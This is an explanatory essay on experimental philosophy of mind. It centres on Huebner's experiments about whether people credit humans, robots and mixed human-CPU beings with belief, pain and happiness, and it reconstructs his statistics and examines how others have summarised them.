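# Robot Bodies with Human Brains, Human Bodies with Computer Brains: Experiments on Who Is Thought to Feel

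## Why philosophers put computer brains in human bodies

Experimental philosophers put philosophical questions to people without philosophical training and analyse the answers with the methods of psychology. Since the late 2000s, some of this work has examined which beings ordinary people think have thoughts and which they think have feelings. In 2010 the philosopher Bryce Huebner published two experiments on four imaginary beings that all behave like a person. Each has either a human or a robot body, controlled by either a human brain or a computer processor (CPU). Participants were about equally willing to say that each of the four had beliefs, but less willing to say that a being felt pain or happiness if part of it was artificial.

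The experiments bear on an old dispute over whether having a mind depends on what a thing is made of or only on how its parts work together. Philosophers on both sides had long appealed to intuitions about strange cases, many involving bodies with something other than an ordinary brain in the head.

### Functionalism and the meaning of "pain"

Functionalism is the view that a mental state is defined by its causes, its effects and its relations to other states, whatever it is made of. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares mental states to mousetraps, which can be made of almost any material as long as they catch or kill mice. The entry *Functionalism* (2004) in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a deliberately simple account of pain as the state that bodily injury tends to cause, and that tends to make a creature anxious, believe that something is wrong with its body,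 and want the state to end. Unless a stronger desire gets in the way, the state also causes wincing or moaning. On this account, any creature with a state that plays this role is in pain. In humans the state might be the firing of certain nerve fibres, and in an android it might be something in silicon.

For functionalists, the role of pain includes its inner causes and effects as well as outward behaviour. A person can moan convincingly without being in pain, as actors do, or keep still through determination while in agony. Two beings may therefore behave alike for a while but differ in the inner organisation that matters to functionalists.

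Functionalists disagree about where to get the list of causes and effects that defines a mental state. Psychofunctionalists think it should come from scientific psychology. Analytic functionalists, including the American philosopher David Lewis, hold that it is part of the everyday meaning of the word for that state. Lewis wanted the definitions to "include only platitudes which are common knowledge among us". Ned Block quotes this line in *Troubles with Functionalism* (1978) in order to attack it.

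Block shows how such a definition works with a toy theory of pain. Skin damage causes pain; pain causes worry and a cry of "ouch"; worry causes a wrinkled brow. The next step, which Lewis adapted from the logician Frank Ramsey, is to take out the mental words and put variables in their place. With an arrow for "causes", the result is:

x is in pain if and only if ∃F₁ ∃F₂ (skin damage → F₁, F₁ → "ouch", F₁ → F₂, F₂ → wrinkled brow, and x is in F₁)

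In words, there are two states that stand in these causal relations, and x is in the first of them. The formula no longer contains the words "pain" and "worry", and it doesn't restrict what F₁ and F₂ are made of. Block points out that somebody could easily build a machine that satisfies the formula but feels nothing, using artificial skin, a movable brow and a tape-recorded "ouch". A functionalist will reply that the real list of platitudes is far longer, but Block doubts that a longer list would help.

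Analytic functionalism has implications for how people use words like "pain", because it concerns meanings that every competent speaker is supposed to know. Someone who believes that a being has a state with all the causes and effects of pain should be willing to call it pain, even after learning that a processor produces it. Folk functionalism is the empirical claim that ordinary people do think of mental states this way. Psychofunctionalism doesn't imply that they do, because it leaves the defining roles for psychologists to discover.

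### A Martian, a nation and some water pipes

Lewis's best-known case is a Martian with hydraulics where humans have nerves. When somebody pinches his skin, small cavities in his feet inflate. The inflation has the causes and effects that pain has in people: it distresses him, and he tries to make the pinching stop. Lewis took it that the Martian is in pain. (He also imagined a madman whose pain has bizarre causes and effects, and so tied the role to what is normal for a population. For an ordinary Martian the complication changes nothing.)

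The obvious objection is that a list of causes and effects leaves out how pain feels. Lewis (1983), in *Postscript to "Mad Pain and Martian Pain"*, replied that he denied nothing the critic wanted to say about feeling. For Lewis, having pain and feeling pain are the same thing, so a theory of what makes a state pain is already a theory of what it is like to be in that state. He conceded only that someone who has never tasted Vegemite does not know what it is like. He argued that such a person lacks abilities, such as recognising and imagining the taste, and not information.

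Block, by contrast, uses two cases to question whether functional organisation is enough for a mind. In the first, a body looks human from outside but has a hollow head full of little men, each of whom carries out one instruction from a table describing a person's mind. In the second, larger version, the government of China gives each of a billion citizens a two-way radio and connects them to one another and to an artificial body, with satellites displaying the system's current state for all to see. For an hour, the system has the functional organisation of a single human mind. Block thinks there is at least an initial doubt about whether it has any mental states, and a special doubt about whether there is anything it is like to be the system.

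He supports the intuition with two arguments. First, he concedes that a brain seems no more suited to producing feeling than a crowd of little men, but people know that they have brains and that they feel. This gives them good reason to set aside doubts about brains, but not doubts about the crowd. Second, the best explanation of why the artificial body screams and winces is that its builders designed it to mimic humans. This argument also applies to robots, and it gives a person grounds for doubting a robot's pain without relying on any theory about flesh.

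The special doubt rests on a distinction that all the later experiments use. There is something it is like to be in a phenomenal state, such as pain. An intentional state, such as the belief that 2+2=4, is about something. ("Intentional" here doesn't mean deliberate, and many states, such as fear of a dog, seem to be both phenomenal and intentional.) Block argued that functional organisation seems to determine what someone believes but may not determine what their experiences feel like. Suppose that one of two identical twins has had colour-inverting lenses in his eyes since birth. By the age of 21 the twins could be functionally equivalent, yet grass may look to one as fire hydrants look to the other. Now suppose that one person believes p and disbelieves q, while another believes q and disbelieves p. It is hard to see how that difference could never show in their behaviour.

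In their *Introduction* to a volume on Block's work, Pautz and Stoljar explain his considered view that the China system has beliefs, desires and intelligence but should count as having no experience. Block is more cautious about Commander Data, the android from *Star Trek*. If Data has a silicon brain and his states match human ones in everything that common sense knows about them, Block thinks he has beliefs but leaves open whether he feels anything. A functional zombie, a term in the title of Huebner's 2010 paper, is a being with the organisation of a conscious person but no phenomenal states. It can be made of anything, unlike the more famous philosophical zombie, which copies a human being atom for atom.

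John Searle went further than Block. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), he imagined himself in a room, following English rules for matching Chinese symbols so well that his written answers pass for a native speaker's, although he understands no Chinese. He answered the suggestion that a program might instead copy the firing of a Chinese speaker's neurons by imagining a man operating a network of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse. The pipes reproduce the formal pattern of the firing, but in his view they lack the causal powers by which a brain produces understanding. He concluded that running the right program is not enough to give a computer intentional states such as understanding or belief. He allowed that Martians with brains made of other materials might well have minds, and he considered it an empirical question whether a given material will work, like whether photosynthesis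 can happen without chlorophyll.

Searle also discussed a robot with a brain-shaped computer in its skull and behaviour that nobody could tell from a human's. He agreed that people would find it irresistible to credit the robot with a mind if they knew nothing more about it, but he thought they would stop once they learned that a formal program produced the behaviour. Lewis's and Block's views suggest different predictions about a human body run by a processor. People who thought like Lewis would credit it with both belief and pain, provided they took its states to play the right roles, while people who thought like Block would credit it with belief but hesitate over pain. If Searle was right, people would not credit it with belief or pain.

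### Asking about a corporation

Philosophers ran these experiments because nobody had checked whether other people shared their intuitions. In Scientific American's *Can a Robot, an Insect or God Be Aware?*, Joshua Knobe describes how philosophers used to think about a case alone and then write down what they assumed people would find intuitive. Knobe has more recently argued, in *Conflicting Intuitions*, that when thought experiments provoke opposite reactions, the conflict is mostly within individuals, who feel drawn both ways, and less between groups. If so, a philosopher who reports only one reaction gives an incomplete account even of their own intuitions.

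Knobe and Jesse Prinz (2008) turned the question into an experiment about a company, which has plans and policies but no body or brain. Participants read ten sentences about "Acme Corp." and rated each from 1 ("sounds weird") to 7 ("sounds natural"). The five sentences that ascribed states such as believing that profits would rise or intending to release a product had mean ratings from 5.2 to 6.6. The other five, which ascribed states such as great joy, excruciating pain or vividly imagining a purple square, had mean ratings from 2.1 to 4.7. Justin Sytsma and Edouard Machery give these figures in their critical reply, *How to study Folk Intuitions about Phenomenal Consciousness* (2009).

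In a further study, Knobe and Prinz compared sentences with and without the word "feeling". The statement that Acme "regrets its recent decision" had a mean score of 6.1, compared with 2.8 for "is feeling regret". The statement that it was upset about a court ruling scored 5.3, compared with 1.9 for "feeling upset". They concluded that ordinary people have a concept of phenomenal consciousness, and that they apply it according to a thing's physical make-up as well as its function. However, the thing did not seem to need a human-like body. When participants read about a chair that a sorceress had enchanted so that it could think, plan and complain, they gave a mean score of 5.6 when asked whether it could feel happy or sad, compared with 1.8 for Acme.

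Sytsma and Machery objected that a company differs from a person in much more than what it is made of, since it cannot smile, cry or lie awake. Somebody with no concept of phenomenal consciousness might find "Acme is experiencing great joy" odd simply because Acme cannot do what joyful creatures do. The enchanted chair fits this explanation, since it is a single agent that complains when it does not get its way. Knobe and Prinz had tried to answer this objection in advance by imagining a firm in which falling cash flow triggers a warning, and departments then halt their projects and reflect on their mistakes, much as a depressed person might. Sytsma and Machery replied that participants may not have pictured Acme that way, and that the everyday notion of depression includes sleeplessness, changes of appetite and headaches.

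To show that people notice the difference, they had 22 students rate sentences about Acme's behaviour. Things that companies do, such as suing a competitor or building a factory, scored between 6.2 and 6.7, while things that individuals do, such as walking the dog, scored between 1.2 and 2.0. Another 51 students rated the original mental sentences, and the gap was similar. "Acme Corporation has insomnia" scored 2.0 and "Acme Corporation is getting depressed" scored 1.9. This similarity makes the behavioural explanation plausible, but it does not prove that the people who rated the sentences about joy and pain were thinking of behaviour.

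Their case against the "feeling" result is more mixed. They noticed that the sentences without "feeling" had mentioned what Acme regretted or was upset about, while the sentences with it had not. When they gave this detail only to the sentences with "feeling", those sentences scored higher, with 3.9 for "feeling regret about its recent decision" against 3.2 for plain "regrets", and 3.9 against 3.0 for the "upset" pair. Neither difference reached the usual 5 per cent level of significance, and the sentences were still mismatched, now in the opposite direction. Among the sentences from both studies that included the detail, those with "feeling" still scored lower, 3.9 against 6.1 for regret and 3.9 against 5.3 for upset, though this comparison is only suggestive because the two studies had different participants. A third study did use properly matched sentences, after a passage that defined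 depression as a fall in activity in response to a bad situation. "Acme Corporation is depressed" scored 4.1 and "is feeling depressed" 4.0. With 48 participants, the test had about a three in four chance of detecting a large effect and a lower chance of detecting a moderate one.

### Comparing like with like

The objection about behaviour still holds despite these doubts, and Sytsma and Machery drew a rule from it. To show that people have a concept of phenomenal consciousness, researchers should find two beings with equivalent behavioural and functional descriptions and test whether people still attribute feelings to them differently. Companies are too unlike people for this test, and an android such as Data may be so humanlike that no difference would show. Sytsma and Machery proposed using a simple robot that does not look human and acts as if it saw red or felt pain, and comparing it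 with a human whose behaviour is described in the same words.

They admitted that the proposal only narrows the gap. A participant who is told that a robot and a man behave alike in one scene may still suppose that the man can do a great deal that the robot cannot. Another difficulty is that any plain contrast between a robot and a human changes the body and the controller together. If people deny pain to the robot, the reason might be the metal casing or the processor inside.

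An ordinary robot differs from a human in both body and controller, so comparing the two can't show which difference makes people doubt that the robot feels. A crossed-substrate design separates the effects of body and controller by combining each kind of body with each kind of controller. Huebner's four beings are the human-brain, the human-CPU, the robot-brain and the robot-CPU, with the body named first. All of them are individuals, and the short story that introduces them (the vignette) describes their behaviour in the same terms. The human-brain differs from the human-CPU only in its controller, and from the robot-brain only in its body.

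## Huebner's first experiment: belief and pain

Huebner named all four beings David and had each participant read about only one of them. Participants then rated their agreement with two statements, that David believes that 2+2=4 and that David feels pain, on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Huebner analysed answers from 95 people, of whom 22 read about the human-brain, 25 about the human-CPU, 23 about the robot-brain and 25 about the robot-CPU.

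Participants each read about only one David, so they couldn't compare a man with a robot and conclude that the experimenter expected them to report a difference. The design also means that each average comes from 25 people or fewer, so some of the variation between averages will reflect who happened to be in which group. The belief and pain ratings for each David, however, come from the same people.

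Believing a simple sum involves little or no feeling, so it contrasts sharply with pain and makes a clearer test than seeing a colour. Sytsma and Machery later ran the experiment they had proposed, using a simple robot called Jimmy. Sytsma explains in *The Robots of the Dawn of Experimental Philosophy of Mind* that Jimmy has a video camera, wheels and two grasping arms, and can pick out a box of a given colour and put it in front of a door. Reuter reports in *Experimental Philosophy of Consciousness* that, on a scale from 1 ("clearly no") to 7 ("clearly yes"), participants without philosophical training gave a mean rating of 5.15 for whether Jimmy saw red, but only 2.54 for whether he felt pain.

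One explanation is that "seeing" can mean just picking up information. McLaughlin and Rose, in *On the Matter of Robot Minds*, hold that butterflies can see, and even have colour constancy, without having visual experiences. Huebner also suspected that "seeing red" was ambiguous, but he conceded he might be wrong. Sytsma had told him that the answers did not form the two clusters one would expect if some people had taken the phrase to mean detecting a colour and others to mean experiencing it.

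### The average ratings

Huebner tested for differences between the groups with an analysis of variance, which compares the differences between group averages with the spread of answers within each group. The result, F, is larger when the averages are farther apart. The p-value is the probability of getting an F at least that large if the type of being made no difference, and researchers usually call a result significant when p is below .05.

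For belief, the four beings did not differ significantly (F(3,94) = 2.30, p = .083). For pain they did (F(3,94) = 8.755, p < .001). These F values imply that the type of being accounted for about 7 per cent of the variation in the belief ratings and about 22 per cent of the variation in the pain ratings. (With 95 people in four groups, the second number in the brackets should be 91. Huebner seems to have printed the figure for the whole sample, but the slip makes no practical difference.)

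Huebner then compared the four beings in pairs, which took six tests. Running more tests makes a significant result more likely to occur by chance, so he used the Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by six. The human-brain scored higher for pain than the human-CPU (p = .014), the robot-brain (p = .027) and the robot-CPU (p < .001). The three beings with an artificial part did not differ significantly from one another (all p > .15).

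The p-values and group sizes also allow a rough estimate of how far the average pain ratings fell, measured in standard deviations (how widely individual ratings spread around their group's average). Ratings fell by about 0.9 standard deviations when David had a processor in place of his brain, by about 0.9 when he had a robot body but kept his brain, and by about 1.5 when he had both a processor and a robot body. These sizes are reconstructed from the published tests, but they make it unlikely that one kind of artificial part mattered much more than the other. Huebner did not test this directly. His design crosses two bodies with two controllers, but his analysis treats the four combinations as unrelated types, so it does not estimate the effects of body and controller separately.

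Belief ratings came close to differing significantly between the human-brain and the robot-CPU (p = .086), but not between any other pair (p > .40). By the same backward calculation, belief fell by about 0.7 standard deviations between those two beings, roughly half as far as pain did. With groups this small, a real difference of moderate size could easily miss significance, and Huebner complained that researchers too often treat non-significant differences as unimportant. Finding out whether belief fell reliably less than pain requires a separate test of the interaction.

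### Recovering the individual answers

Huebner pointed out that a mean of 3 on a five-point scale could come from a group in which everyone is undecided, or from one in which half the people strongly agree and half strongly disagree. He therefore sorted the ratings into three categories, combining strong and mild agreement into one, strong and mild disagreement into another, and leaving the neutral midpoint as the third. For each being, he used a chi-square test to check whether the three categories were equally common.

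Chi-square (χ²) measures how far the observed counts are from the expected ones. To calculate it, one squares the difference between the observed and expected counts in each category, divides by the expected count, and adds up the results. With three categories, χ² must exceed 5.99 to be significant at the 5 per cent level.

Huebner printed the pain counts for the two mixed beings. Of the 25 people who read about the human-CPU, 11 agreed that he felt pain, 6 were neutral and 8 disagreed. An even split would put 25/3, or 8.33, in each category, so

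χ² = [(11 − 8.33)² + (6 − 8.33)² + (8 − 8.33)²] / 8.33 = 12.67 / 8.33 = 1.52

This matches the published value. For the robot-brain, 9 people agreed, 7 were neutral and 7 disagreed. With an expected count of 7.67 for each answer, χ² is 0.35, which also matches the published value.

For the other two beings Huebner gave only the number of participants and the value of χ², but the calculation also works in reverse. If N people give a, b and c answers in the three categories, the formula simplifies to

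χ² = 3(a² + b² + c²)/N − N

and therefore

a² + b² + c² = N(N + χ²)/3

For the human-brain, N is 22 and χ² is 24.36, so the squares of the three counts must add up to 340. The only three whole numbers that add up to 22 and whose squares add up to 340 are 18, 4 and 0. For the robot-CPU, N is 25 and χ² is 5.84, so the squares must add up to 257, and the only solution is 14, 6 and 5.

We can't tell from the arithmetic alone which number belongs to which answer, but we can infer it from the average ratings. The human-brain had the highest pain ratings, so the 18 people must have agreed. The robot-CPU had the lowest, so the 14 almost certainly disagreed. That leaves either 5 or 6 who agreed that the robot-CPU felt pain.

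For the belief answers, the same method gives counts of 16, 6 and 0 for the human-brain, 15, 5 and 3 for the robot-brain, and 16, 9 and 0 for the robot-CPU. The counts for the human-CPU could be either 16, 5 and 4 or 14, 10 and 1. If the largest number in each set is the number of people who agreed, as the high belief ratings suggest, the reconstructed results are as follows.

| Being | Participants | Agreed that David believes 2+2=4 | Agreed that David feels pain |
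|---|---|---|---|
| Human-brain | 22 | 16 (73%) | 18 (82%) |
| Human-CPU | 25 | 16 or 14 (64% or 56%) | 11 (44%) |
| Robot-brain | 23 | 15 (65%) | 9 (39%) |
| Robot-CPU | 25 | 16 (64%) | 5 or 6 (20% or 24%) |

Agreement about belief is almost the same for the robot with a human brain and the robot with a CPU, and only a little higher for the human with a human brain. The average ratings fall slightly more, which must be due to how strongly people agreed or to whether the others were neutral or disagreed, since the three categories don't show either. Agreement about pain roughly halves when either the body or the brain is artificial, and roughly halves again when both are.

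Six of the 22 people who read about David as an ordinary man (the human-brain case) did not agree that he believed that 2+2=4. They may have thought "believes" was an odd word for something David simply knows, or they may have noticed that nobody had told them about his arithmetic. Whatever their reasons, only 73 per cent agreed about the ordinary man, so the 64 per cent agreement for the robot-CPU should be compared with that figure rather than with 100 per cent.

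A study by Fiala, Arico and Nichols, which Sytsma discusses, had a similar result. They described a normal student who had correctly picked out a green box, and asked participants to tick every statement that seemed right. Only 16 of 28 ticked "Timmy saw green". Sytsma suspected that the wording and order of the statements had discouraged people from ticking it. When he repeated the study with a blue box and a slightly different story, 67.5 per cent ticked the corresponding statement about the student, so about a third still did not. Results for an artificial being are therefore hard to interpret without results for a human on the same questionnaire. Huebner's design includes this comparison.

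### Divided over the mixed beings

Participants were divided over whether a David who was part human and part machine felt pain. For the human-CPU, 11 agreed that he did and 8 disagreed; for the robot-brain, 9 agreed and 7 disagreed. The χ² was low in both cases, so the answers were consistent with an even three-way split. For the robot-CPU, the test narrowly missed significance (p = .059), although more than half of the participants seem to have denied that he felt pain.

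An even three-way split is a slightly odd standard of comparison, because someone ticking boxes at random on a five-point scale would choose one of the two "agree" boxes 40 per cent of the time, the neutral box 20 per cent and one of the two "disagree" boxes 40 per cent. Measured against that pattern, χ² is about 0.7 for the human-CPU and 1.8 for the robot-brain, still far below 5.99. The answers could therefore reflect a population in which some people confidently grant these beings pain and others confidently deny it, or one in which most people have no settled view. The three-way counts cannot separate these possibilities, because they combine "agree" with "strongly agree".

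Lewis, Block and Searle would be expected to differ most clearly about the human-CPU. Searle's view fits the answers worst, since most participants granted this David a belief even though a processor was running his body. It is harder to choose between Lewis and Block. As a group, participants fit Block's view because more of them granted belief than pain. But 11 people granted pain, and some or all of them may also have granted belief, as Lewis's view would suggest.

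The totals show only that between 3 and 14 of the 25 people gave Block's combination of answers, agreeing that the human-CPU had the belief without agreeing that he felt pain. A table of how each person answered both questions would give the exact number. Without one, we can't rule out that the group result might come from a small minority who sharply distinguished belief from pain, while most people treated the two alike.

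### How others have summarised the result

Short accounts of Huebner's work tend to leave out this disagreement. In Scientific American, Knobe reported that participants were willing to say that a robot who "acted exactly like a human being" had a belief, but not that it felt happy. His example comes from Huebner's second experiment, though he used it to make a general point about feeling. But he wrote that the reluctance did not seem to be due entirely to the processor, because people also responded to whether the body looked human.

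In *Intuitions about phenomenal consciousness* (2008), a Mind Hacks post about Knobe's article, the blogger quoted this remark but left the qualification out of the summary, which said that one key factor seemed to be how human the body looks and not what people think about the machinery that does the thinking. The pain results contradict this. The human-CPU has a completely human body, yet 44 per cent of participants agreed that he felt pain, compared with 82 per cent for the human-brain. In the reconstructed figures, changing the machinery lowered agreement as much as changing the body did.

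The same figures count against what philosophers call the embodiment hypothesis, which Knobe introduced in his article. It holds that people ascribe feelings only to creatures with the right sort of body. The hypothesis correctly predicts that the robot-brain will score lower for pain than the human-brain. But if "body" means the part of David that is not his controller, it doesn't explain why the human-CPU scored lower too. "Only" is also too strong, since 9 of 23 people said that a being with a robot body felt pain. Counting the brain as part of the body would help explain the human-CPU's score, but those nine answers would still need an explanation.

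McLaughlin and Rose make the opposite mistake. They see no reason to doubt that a cyborg with a body of silicon and steel and a normal human brain would have both human-level intelligence and phenomenal consciousness, and they cite Huebner as evidence that "the folk" agree. Yet only 9 of the 23 people who read about the robot with a human brain agreed that he felt pain. With a sample that small, the figure in the population could plausibly be anywhere from about 22 to 59 per cent, so a majority is possible, but the experiment does not establish one. The belief answers fit their claim better, since 15 of 23 agreed that he believed that 2+2=4, although believing this falls well short of human-level intelligence. The happiness answers in Huebner's second experiment also fit their claim better than the pain answers do.

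### Why people deny a robot pain

Ratings on a scale do not show people's reasons for them, but Huebner reports some evidence about reasons from Sytsma, who had asked participants to justify their claim that a simple robot could not feel pain. They tended to mention what it was made of, and Sytsma summarised their answers as "metal, mechanical, non-biological, and so on". On his faculty page, Huebner lists this paper among his survey experiments and says he has become "more and more skeptical of survey methods".

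These answers are weaker evidence against folk functionalism than they seem, even though a functionalist should not care whether a thing is metal. People often explain a judgement by pointing to the most obvious feature of the case, and a robot's most obvious feature is that it is a metal machine. "Mechanical" may also describe how something works, not just what it is made of. Someone who calls a robot mechanical might mean that it follows fixed routines and has no worries or wishes, which would be a functionalist's reason for denying that it feels pain. The participants were also explaining their answers about a simple robot, which plainly cannot do most of what David can.

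The answers do fit the results for David in one respect. A processor is as "non-biological" as a steel arm, so a person who thinks pain requires living tissue has some reason to hesitate over both mixed beings. Each has one biological part and one artificial part, and such a person would have to decide which part matters for pain. If people decide differently, or cannot decide, their answers would show the kind of division Huebner found.

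Sytsma describes another explanation, from Fiala, Arico and Nichols. They think people have a fast, automatic tendency to ascribe all kinds of mental states, including pain, to anything that has a face or responds to others. People can override this tendency through slower reflection, partly by drawing on the familiar cultural idea that robots cannot feel pain or emotion. A participant filling in a questionnaire has time to reflect in this way. On this account, someone who denies that the robot with a CPU feels pain may be repeating that idea rather than applying a concept of pain that excludes silicon.

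This could explain much of the fall for the two beings with robot bodies. It is less convincing for the human-CPU, because it relies on the word "robot" and he has a man's body, so he is not a robot in the everyday sense. Participants might still have extended the commonplace to him because robots and computers go together in films and novels, and Huebner's experiment cannot rule this out.

The way people think about pain may also have affected the results. Philosophers usually assume, as Lewis did, that having a pain and feeling it are the same thing. Reuter reviews evidence that many other people do not. In one study, he and Sytsma described soldiers who are seriously injured in battle but say they feel no pain until the battle is over. Just over 70 per cent of participants said that during the battle an injured soldier has pain but does not feel it. In another, he, Sytsma and Phillips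 described a woman who suddenly seems to feel a pain in her ankle after taking an antidepressant, and 65 per cent accepted that she might merely be hallucinating the pain.

Reuter and Sytsma concluded that most people probably think of pain as located in a part of the body, not as a conscious mental state. Other researchers have disputed this, and some of their experiments suggest that people's answers depend heavily on context or that "pain" has more than one everyday meaning. If Reuter and Sytsma are right about even some people, those people may not think a steel ankle can contain a pain, whatever brain it is connected to. A robot body could then lower the pain ratings for a reason that has little to do with consciousness.

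This view of pain would not explain why the human-CPU also lost so much. He has an ordinary ankle, and if pain is in the ankle, it should be there whether his nerves lead to a brain or a processor. But Huebner asked about feeling, so participants who held this view might still have doubted that he could feel the pain. The two cases would then have lost roughly equal amounts for different reasons, the robot-brain because his body seemed unable to contain a pain and the human-CPU because his processor seemed unable to feel it.

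## Huebner's second experiment: belief and happiness

Pain may be an unusual feeling to ask about if many people think of it as something in a limb. In his second experiment, Huebner asked about an emotion instead. Participants again read about one of the four beings and rated two statements on the five-point scale, one that he believes that triangles have three sides and one that he feels happy when he gets what he wants. Each group had between 26 and 29 people.

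The belief is another piece of elementary mathematics, so it is easy to compare with 2+2=4. The happiness statement names a different feeling from "David feels pain", but it also describes an occasion for the feeling and presupposes that David wants things. Someone who agrees with it therefore credits him with a desire as well as an emotion.

### Why Huebner wrote "feels happy"

Huebner put "feels" in the sentence because Knobe and Prinz's participants had rated sentences about Acme's regret much lower with "feeling" than without it. He assumed the word would direct participants to the phenomenal state. By the time he published, he knew that Sytsma and Machery had found no such difference for "depressed" and had unpublished data showing much the same for anger. He replied that the word was only a safeguard and that his results did not depend on it.

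That is right if most people already take "happy" to mean a feeling. But if it can also mean that someone's wishes have come true, and the word "feels" does not rule this out, then some of those who agreed may have meant little more than that David's desire was satisfied.

Arico (2010), in *Folk Psychology, Consciousness, and Context Effects*, tested the word "feeling" with better-matched sentences. Some participants read about groups and others about individuals, so "McDonalds is upset" was matched with "Donald is upset". Each sentence appeared with and without "feeling", and with and without a context such as "about the court's recent ruling". The word made no reliable difference to how natural the sentences sounded, without a context (p = .20) or with one (p = .53). Adding a context made the sentences about groups sound much more natural but had no detectable effect on those about individuals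 (p = .89).

The effect of context matters for comparing Huebner's experiments, because the happiness statement includes a context, "when he gets what he wants", and the pain statement doesn't. David is an individual, which suggests that the extra words had little effect. However, Arico's individuals were ordinary people, whose being upset hardly needs explaining, so context might make more difference for a robot.

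Research on what people mean by "happy" gives Huebner's choice better support. Reuter describes a study by Kneer and Haybron about George, a cheerful and contented man whose family and friends secretly despise him. 71 per cent of participants considered him very happy. In another study, by Reuter, Messerli and Barlassina, a clear majority called a person happy if, and only if, the person felt pleasure most of the time. Both results closely connect the everyday notion of happiness to how someone feels, so the word "happy" may have been enough for Huebner's purpose without "feels".

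### The ratings

Belief ratings hardly varied between the four beings (F(3,105) = .423, p = .737). The type of being accounted for about 1 per cent of the variation, compared with about 7 per cent in the first experiment, and no pair came anywhere near a significant difference. Happiness ratings did vary (F(3,105) = 4.51, p = .005), and here the type of being accounted for about 11 per cent, half the figure for pain. (Huebner's note on this test says "pain", evidently a slip carried over from the first experiment.)

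After correction for the six comparisons, the ordinary man (human-brain) scored higher for happiness than the human-CPU (p = .041) and the robot-CPU (p = .004). No other pair differed significantly (all p > .299), including the ordinary man and the robot with a human brain.

The chi-square values again let us work out how many people gave each kind of answer. For happiness, the counts are 22, 7 and 0 for the human-brain; 12, 9 and 7 for the human-CPU; 15, 7 and 4 for the robot-brain; and 11, 11 and 6 for the robot-CPU. For belief, they are 22, 3 and 2 for the human-brain; 20, 4 and 4 for the human-CPU; 19, 5 and 2 for the robot-brain; and 21, 5 and 2 for the robot-CPU.

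Huebner reports 27 people in the human-brain group for belief and 29 for happiness. One of these sizes looks like a misprint, but each fits other published figures. Splitting 29 people into groups of 22, 7 and 0 gives exactly the published happiness value of 26.14, and no three-way split of 27 does. The analysis of variance fits a group of 27, because F(3,105) implies 109 participants across all groups. Perhaps two people rated David's happiness but skipped the question about triangles, and the analysis left them out because it needed both answers.

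The counts are harder to match to the answers than they were for pain, because those for the two beings with processors are so even, but the average ratings help. Calculated backward as before, happiness fell by about 0.7 standard deviations for the human-CPU, 0.5 for the robot-brain and 0.9 for the robot-CPU, relative to the human-brain. If nobody denied happiness to the ordinary man, his 7 remaining answers were neutral, and scoring agreement as 1, neutrality as 0 and disagreement as −1 gives a rough fall for each possible arrangement of the other counts. For the robot-CPU, the fall would be between 0.8 and 1.0 standard deviations if 11 people agreed, which fits the ratings, but about 1.3 if only 6 did, which is too large. The same check suggests that 15 people agreed about the robot-brain and, less firmly, that 12 agreed about the human-CPU.

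| Being | Agreed that he believes triangles have three sides | Agreed that he feels happy when he gets what he wants |
|---|---|---|
| Human-brain | 22 of 27 (81%) | 22 of 29 (76%) |
| Human-CPU | 20 of 28 (71%) | 12 of 28 (43%) |
| Robot-brain | 19 of 26 (73%) | 15 of 26 (58%) |
| Robot-CPU | 21 of 28 (75%) | 11 of 28 (39%) |

### Does happiness follow the brain?

At first sight, people seem to think that pain requires both a human body and a human brain, while happiness requires only the brain. Agreement about happiness was 76 and 58 per cent for the two beings with human brains, and 43 and 39 per cent for the two with processors. For pain, replacing either the human body or the human brain had cut agreement from 82 per cent to around 40.

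The significance tests make this contrast look sharper than it is. The human-CPU scored significantly below the ordinary man and the robot-brain did not, but their drops were roughly 0.7 and 0.5 standard deviations, and they did not differ significantly from each other. With groups of this size and a correction for six tests, a true drop of half a standard deviation had only about a one in five chance of reaching significance, so the robot body may well have lowered the happiness ratings without the test detecting it.

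The next table combines the groups to make better use of the data. It pools participants by the kind of body they read about, whatever controlled it, and separately by the kind of controller, whatever body it was in.

| David has | Agreed that he feels pain | Agreed that he feels happy |
|---|---|---|
| a human body | 29 of 47 (62%) | 34 of 57 (60%) |
| a robot body | 14 or 15 of 48 (29% or 31%) | 26 of 54 (48%) |
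| a human brain | 27 of 45 (60%) | 37 of 55 (67%) |
| a processor | 16 or 17 of 50 (32% or 34%) | 23 of 56 (41%) |

A processor lowered agreement by a little over 25 percentage points in both experiments. A robot body lowered it by about 30 points for pain but only 12 for happiness. In the counts of people who agreed, the processor's effect on happiness is significant (p = .006) and the body's is not (p = .22). The body's effect is close to the significance threshold in the average ratings, which preserve the difference between mild and strong agreement.

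If people do judge pain and happiness differently, they do so for the robot bodies. Agreement was almost identical for the human-CPU, with 44 per cent agreeing that he felt pain and 43 per cent that he felt happy. For the robot-brain, agreement was 39 per cent for pain and 58 per cent for happiness. Even that gap is uncertain, because one at least as large would appear by chance about one time in five if people were equally willing to attribute the two states. Different people also took part in the two experiments, and the happiness statement came with helpful context.

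A smaller role for the body would make sense if people locate pain, but not happiness, in a limb. Reuter notes that ordinary people, like experts, regard emotions, unlike pain, as mental states. He also reports later work by Weisman and colleagues, who had people rate a single being, such as a beetle or a robot, for many capacities. The answers formed three clusters. One was bodily and included pain, hunger and fear, while another included social emotions such as pride and embarrassment.

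Results for beings with no body are mixed. In *The Analytic Functionalists Were (Probably) Right!*, on The Brains Blog, the philosopher Mark Phelan reports that he and Wesley Buckwalter found people no less willing to ascribe happiness and anger to a ghost than to the same man alive, provided the ghost's states had the right causes and effects. This fits the idea that happiness does not depend much on a body, and counts against the idea that it depends on a brain, because a ghost has neither. But a ghost was once a living person, and angry ghosts are common in stories, so participants may have found a ghost's feelings easier to imagine than those of a man with a processor in his head.

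### Knobe's account

In Scientific American, Knobe used the happiness result to test the embodiment hypothesis, placing Huebner's robot between corporations and God, who has no body. In a study by the psychologists Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner, people credited God with thought, memory and planning, but not with pleasure, pain or fear. In later work, people gave the same pattern of answers about Google.

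About 11 of the 28 people who read about a robot with a processor agreed that it feels happy, and no other answer was more common. People were less willing to attribute happiness to the robot than belief, but the robot fits into this sequence less neatly than Knobe implied when he wrote that people were not willing to say it feels happy.

Knobe also claimed that people were more likely to ascribe feeling to something with a human-looking body when the controller was the same. Both experiments found a difference in that direction, but the pain data support the claim much better than the happiness data he chose to illustrate it. When David had a processor, agreement about happiness barely differed between a human body (43 per cent) and a robot body (39 per cent). The processor mattered about as much as the body for pain and seems to have mattered more for happiness, so an account that stresses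 the human-looking body leaves out the processor's effect.

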